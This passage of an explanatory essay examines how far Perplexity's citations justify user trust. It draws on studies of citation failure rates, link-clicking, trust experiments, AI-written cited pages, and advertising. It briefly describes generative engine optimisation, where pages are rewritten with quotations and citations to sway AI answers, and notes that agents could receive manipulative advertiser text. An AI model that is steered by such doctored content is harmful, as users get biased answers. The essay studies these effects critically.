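|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Answer varied questions | Public site, early 2023 | Citation | Trained annotators | 27.3% |
| Tow Center | Identify a news article from an excerpt | Free version, February 2025 | Answer | Researchers | 37% |
| EBU | Answer news questions | Free version, May–June 2025 | Answer | Journalists | 15% (significant sourcing issues) |
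| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Write a research report | Deep Research, 2025 | Statement | AI model | 97.5% |
| Seo and colleagues | Answer Stack Exchange questions | Sonar for developers, March–April 2026 | Citation | AI model | 34.1% (fidelity) |

The failure rates in the first and last rows, 27.3% of citations in 2023 and 34.1% in 2026, don't establish a decline in quality, because the questions, products, judges and definitions of failure all differ. A citation that exaggerates its source passes in CiteTrace, whereas the 2023 annotators would normally have failed it.

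Whether a study counts citations or answers matters even more. Sonar averaged about 11 gradable citations per answer, so although 34.1% of those citations failed, 87.1% of its answers contained at least one fidelity failure. The broadcasters' study also counted answers, but its figure was only 15%. Its journalists recorded a significant issue only when a sourcing problem materially affected the answer, while a single failed citation counts an answer toward the 87.1%.

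All the studies found that unsupported citations are common. In early 2023 Srinivas expected hallucinations to remain only in "long-tail scenarios", but unsupported citations turned up on popular news questions and on questions that real people had posted online. Except for Deep Research, most citations or statements were supported in the studies that checked them individually. Perplexity matched or beat its rivals in both news tests and had the best recall in 2023, though a company can lead its competitors and still attach bad links to a large share of its sentences. Sonar came sixth of ten on fidelity in 2026.

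These tests provide much less evidence about whether Perplexity is improving. Of these groups, only the BBC has tested it twice in a similar way, in December 2024 and again for the 2025 study. Perplexity's serious sourcing problems became less common between the two rounds, but its accuracy did not improve. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the BBC used the paid version the first time and the free version the second.

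## Whether citations give users good reason to trust an answer

A bad citation does little harm to a reader who opens it and sees that the page doesn't match the sentence. Srinivas's case for links depends on readers doing this at least some of the time. Yet in the 2023 interview with The Cognitive Revolution where he praised the power to verify, he also said that people who already trusted Perplexity didn't need to click. He added that the best way to disrupt Google had turned out to be to "basically make people not click on links".

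### Who opens the links

In January 2025 Pastor asked why anyone would visit the sources if the answer was good. Srinivas replied that people "definitely" click through less on Perplexity than on traditional search engines because they interact with the information differently, but he gave no figure. Even careful readers would click less on Perplexity, because they already have an answer, while Google users often have to click to get one. His remark therefore doesn't prove that people fail to check.

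Experiments give a better idea of how often users check sources. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) had 394 Americans use Perplexity's sonar-pro model to research a disputed question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and write a short essay. They told participants to look for credible and accurate information. One group saw no sources, and four groups saw them in different layouts. Participants asked more than four questions on average, but the mean number of clicks on sources ranged from 0.32 to 0.85 per person, and most people clicked on none. Clicks were rarest in the layout where a card with the page's title and an extract popped up under the mouse. Some of those readers may have checked the source by reading the card instead of clicking.

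Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, watched 12 students use nine AI systems, including Perplexity. They asked the students to evaluate each answer's accuracy but did not mention the references. Hover and click rates were below 25% on every system, and the highest click rate, ChatGPT's, was about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, but these students rarely looked at the references even though they had been asked to judge accuracy.

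About a third of the citations from Perplexity's Sonar model failed on fidelity in the CiteTrace tests. A reader who opened one link in every tenth answer would therefore come across a failed citation about once in 30 answers, and would be slow to notice a problem.

On Wikipedia, a few careful readers can protect everyone else, because thousands of people read the same article and one of them can fix it for the rest. Perplexity generally writes a new answer for each user, so a reader who finds a bad link has checked only their own answer. But the links have let outside researchers measure Perplexity's citations, and a user who knows the results has some basis for deciding how far to trust the service in general.

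### How much a footnote should count

Evidence should raise trust in an answer only if it turns up more often with right answers than with wrong ones. In probability terms, the odds that an answer is right, after seeing the evidence, are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

P(evidence | answer right) / P(evidence | answer wrong)

If Perplexity puts footnotes on right and wrong answers alike, an unopened footnote is no reason to believe one of its answers over another, though it may be a reason to prefer Perplexity to a chatbot that doesn't search. Opening the link can help a user judge a particular answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of Perplexity's answers about the Skellan ferry are right, and that the cited page supports 75% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones. If a user opens the link and the page supports the answer, the probability that the answer is right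 rises from 80% to 92%. If the page doesn't support it, the probability falls to 57%.

People seem to give some weight to citations they haven't opened. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people recruited online each asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations and others saw one or five, as small numbers that showed a web address when the mouse passed over them. For some participants the addresses came from a Google search on the text of the answer, and for others they were random addresses left over from earlier participants' questions. GPT-4 had not used any of these sources, even the relevant ones, to write its answers.

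Mean trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not statistically significant. In a regression, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, so answers with random citations scored only about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their evidence for this is thin. The direct comparison they describe covers only answers whose random citations people had checked. Mean trust in those answers was 7.55, which was not significantly different from trust in answers without citations. The regressions also treat ten ratings from one person as ratings from ten people, which makes every difference look more certain than it is.

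Participants hovered over citations to check them on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. They trusted the answers they checked less than the ones they didn't. Ding and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means monitoring them less, so doubt leads people to check. If that is right, a company could take a low rate of checking as a sign that its users trusted it, whether or not it deserved their trust. Discovering a random citation did not make people significantly less trusting of the answers that followed.

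In a much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control and vaccine schedules. Reference links made people trust the answers more and more willing to share them, and it made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented. The answers did not change, so the links caused the effect. However, the effect was statistically significant on only three topics: jobs lost to AI, civilian oversight of the police and policies against inflation. An invented reference on the right subject may be harder to spot than a link taken from another person's question, which could explain why the two experiments disagree about bad citations.

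Li and Aral also coloured passages to show how confident the model was in them. Trust fell, even when the colours marked confident passages as well as doubtful ones. This complicates Srinivas's claim that accuracy earns trust, because a company that is open about the weak parts of an answer may earn less trust than one that just adds footnotes.

The study that used Perplexity's own model, by He and Liu, found less of an effect, with no significant overall difference in perceived credibility between people who saw sources and people who didn't. With roughly 80 people in each group, a modest difference could easily have gone undetected. One layout, with the sources in a sidebar next to the text, did increase agreement with the claim under discussion, so visible sources may persuade people without making the answer seem more credible.

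Votes on real questions are consistent with the two trust experiments. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared two anonymous answers to a question of their own. Voters favoured answers with more citations. The researchers had an AI model check the cited pages in about 800 conversations. In their statistical model of the votes, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. This is a correlation, and something else about heavily cited answers may have won the votes. Voters were also less keen on answers that cited Wikipedia, the site Srinivas took as a model. Miroyan and colleagues suspect that its articles are too broad for many questions and updated too slowly for news.

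Citations may sway specialists less. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 choices between pairs of answers to scientific questions, made by researchers who could look at the cited sources. An answer with one standard deviation more citations, relative to its rival, was 3.5 percentage points less likely to be chosen, while a similar increase in the variety of its sources made it 1.8 points more likely. These effects are small, but adding more citations evidently didn't help.

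Hou and colleagues also had four AI models judge the same pairs without access to the sources. All four favoured varied citations more strongly than the humans did. The same increase in variety made an answer between 5.2 and 7.5 points more likely to win. Developers often use AI judges instead of people to produce training data, so they could end up rewarding answers that merely look well sourced.

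### Errors in the sources

Opening a link doesn't help much if the page is wrong. Srinivas's remedy is to combine several sources. He told Pastor that Google's answer boxes inherit "imperfections in some databases", giving the example of a person's age being out of date on their birthday. In the September 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he argued that using many sources also protects against manipulation. He said he could pay someone to write good reviews on Google Maps, but not necessarily on every platform. If a product was bad, he said, someone would say so on YouTube or Reddit.

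Citing several sources gives users more reason to trust an answer if the sources are independent. Three cycling blogs that copied last year's ferry rule from the same page provide hardly more evidence than one. AI has made it much cheaper to fill many sites with similar text, and AI services now cite some of that text.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked the public versions of four services 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers extracted the text of 19,154 of these pages, and Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged 16% of them.

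| Service | Pages cited | Pages flagged as AI-written | Reported share | Share of all pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 6,007 | 1,614 | 27.8% | 26.9% |
| Gemini | 5,168 | 782 | 14.7% | 15.1% |
| Perplexity | 5,636 | 472 | 9.4% | 8.4% |
| ChatGPT | 10,453 | 765 | 7.3% | 7.3% |

The reported shares don't seem to use the same base, so the last column divides the flagged pages by all the pages each service cited. Perplexity had the second-lowest share by either calculation. But if the researchers could read fewer of ChatGPT's pages than of Perplexity's, their order might reverse. Half of Perplexity's flagged pages were cited in answers about health, and on health and politics it often cited Reddit posts that Pangram had flagged.

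A page written with AI isn't necessarily wrong, and the audit did not test whether the flagged pages were accurate. Some were on the US government's archive of medical papers, where a scientist may only have used AI to edit the English. The four services together also cited 28 flagged pages from factually.co, which calls itself an AI-powered research tool and admits on its home page that "Accuracy is hard." These citations are more worrying because a reader who follows them to check an AI's answer finds an answer from another AI.

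The 16% figure also depends on the accuracy of the detector, Pangram. It made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 that the researchers had generated with recent models, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%. However, Allaham and Diakopoulos could only assume that AI had written all 105 articles, and a second detector, GPTZero, disagreed with Pangram on 19 of them. Even with no mistakes on 200 human texts, Pangram could still wrongly flag up to about 1.5% of human-written pages, which would account for nearly 300 of the 3,056 flagged pages. Pangram's makers put that rate at around one in 10,000.

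Site owners can also rewrite their pages so that AI services use them more, which is called generative engine optimisation. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviews 45 studies of it. In the founding experiment, researchers gave GPT-3.5 five web pages for each question and rewrote one of them. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer, weighted towards the answer's opening, from 19.3% to 27.2%. Adding citations raised it to 24.6%. The researchers did not strictly require the additions to be true. The model, like the voters in *Search Arena*, apparently favoured text that looked well sourced.

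The same researchers tried 200 examples on Perplexity and got gains of up to 22% on this measure. But they uploaded the pages as files, so the test can't show whether Perplexity's search would have found them. Martinez found no technique that reliably gets a page retrieved across different services. Perplexity's ranking may therefore keep out many doctored pages, but the wording of any that get through can affect the answer.

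### Advertising and the "accuracy business"

Perplexity began testing ads in 2024, showing them as labelled sponsored responses beneath its answers. It maintained that the ads did not affect the answers. In January 2025 Srinivas told Pastor that he wanted to earn money from free and paying users "without compromising on the quality of the service". By October the company had stopped taking new advertisers, according to EMARKETER, and late that year it began to phase out its existing ads.

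In February 2026, Perplexity executives told the Financial Times why the company was pulling ads. One worried that ads could make users doubt everything the chatbot told them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Perplexity temporarily halts ads over trust concerns* (2026). The phrase "accuracy business" in The Decoder's headline, *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine, calling itself an "accuracy business"*, comes from the same report. Some coverage makes the phrase sound like Srinivas's own, but it came from an unnamed executive.

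The worry about ads is reasonable. EMARKETER cites an Ipsos survey in which 63% of US adults said that ads in AI search results made them trust the results less. But Perplexity had struggled to make money from ads, its advertising chief had left within nine months, and most of its revenue came from subscriptions, so it lost little revenue by giving up ads. The Decoder calls the timing partly a marketing play, since OpenAI had just introduced ads in ChatGPT. TechCentral.ie reports that Perplexity had not ruled out bringing ads back.

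PYMNTS's *Perplexity Pulling Sponsored Answers From AI Platform* reports an executive's view that people will stay with Perplexity and pay for it only if they think no better answer is available. Subscriptions give Perplexity a better incentive to be accurate than ads would, because a subscriber who keeps finding errors can cancel. But the incentive covers only the errors that subscribers notice, and few subscribers open the cited links.

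Srinivas had suggested a different idea in September 2025, in the interview transcribed by The Singju Post, though he said he hadn't thought deeply about it. Companies would advertise to a user's AI agent instead of the user. If someone asked the agent to book an Uber, for example, a rival could offer the ride free, and the agent would decide whether to pass the offer on. The company running the agent would charge the advertisers and share the money with the user. "That way our margins are lower, but our trust is higher," he said.

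This would solve the problem the executives described, since users would no longer see ads beside their answers. It would also remove the label that lets users discount an ad. The recommendation would come from an agent whose operator had taken money from companies seeking their business. Srinivas made the plan conditional on nobody manipulating the agent, but an advertiser's pitch and an attempt at manipulation would both reach it as text. Martinez makes the same point about optimised web pages. A reader can at least compare a footnoted sentence with its source, but a user could check the agent's choice of ride only by seeing the offers it had turned down.
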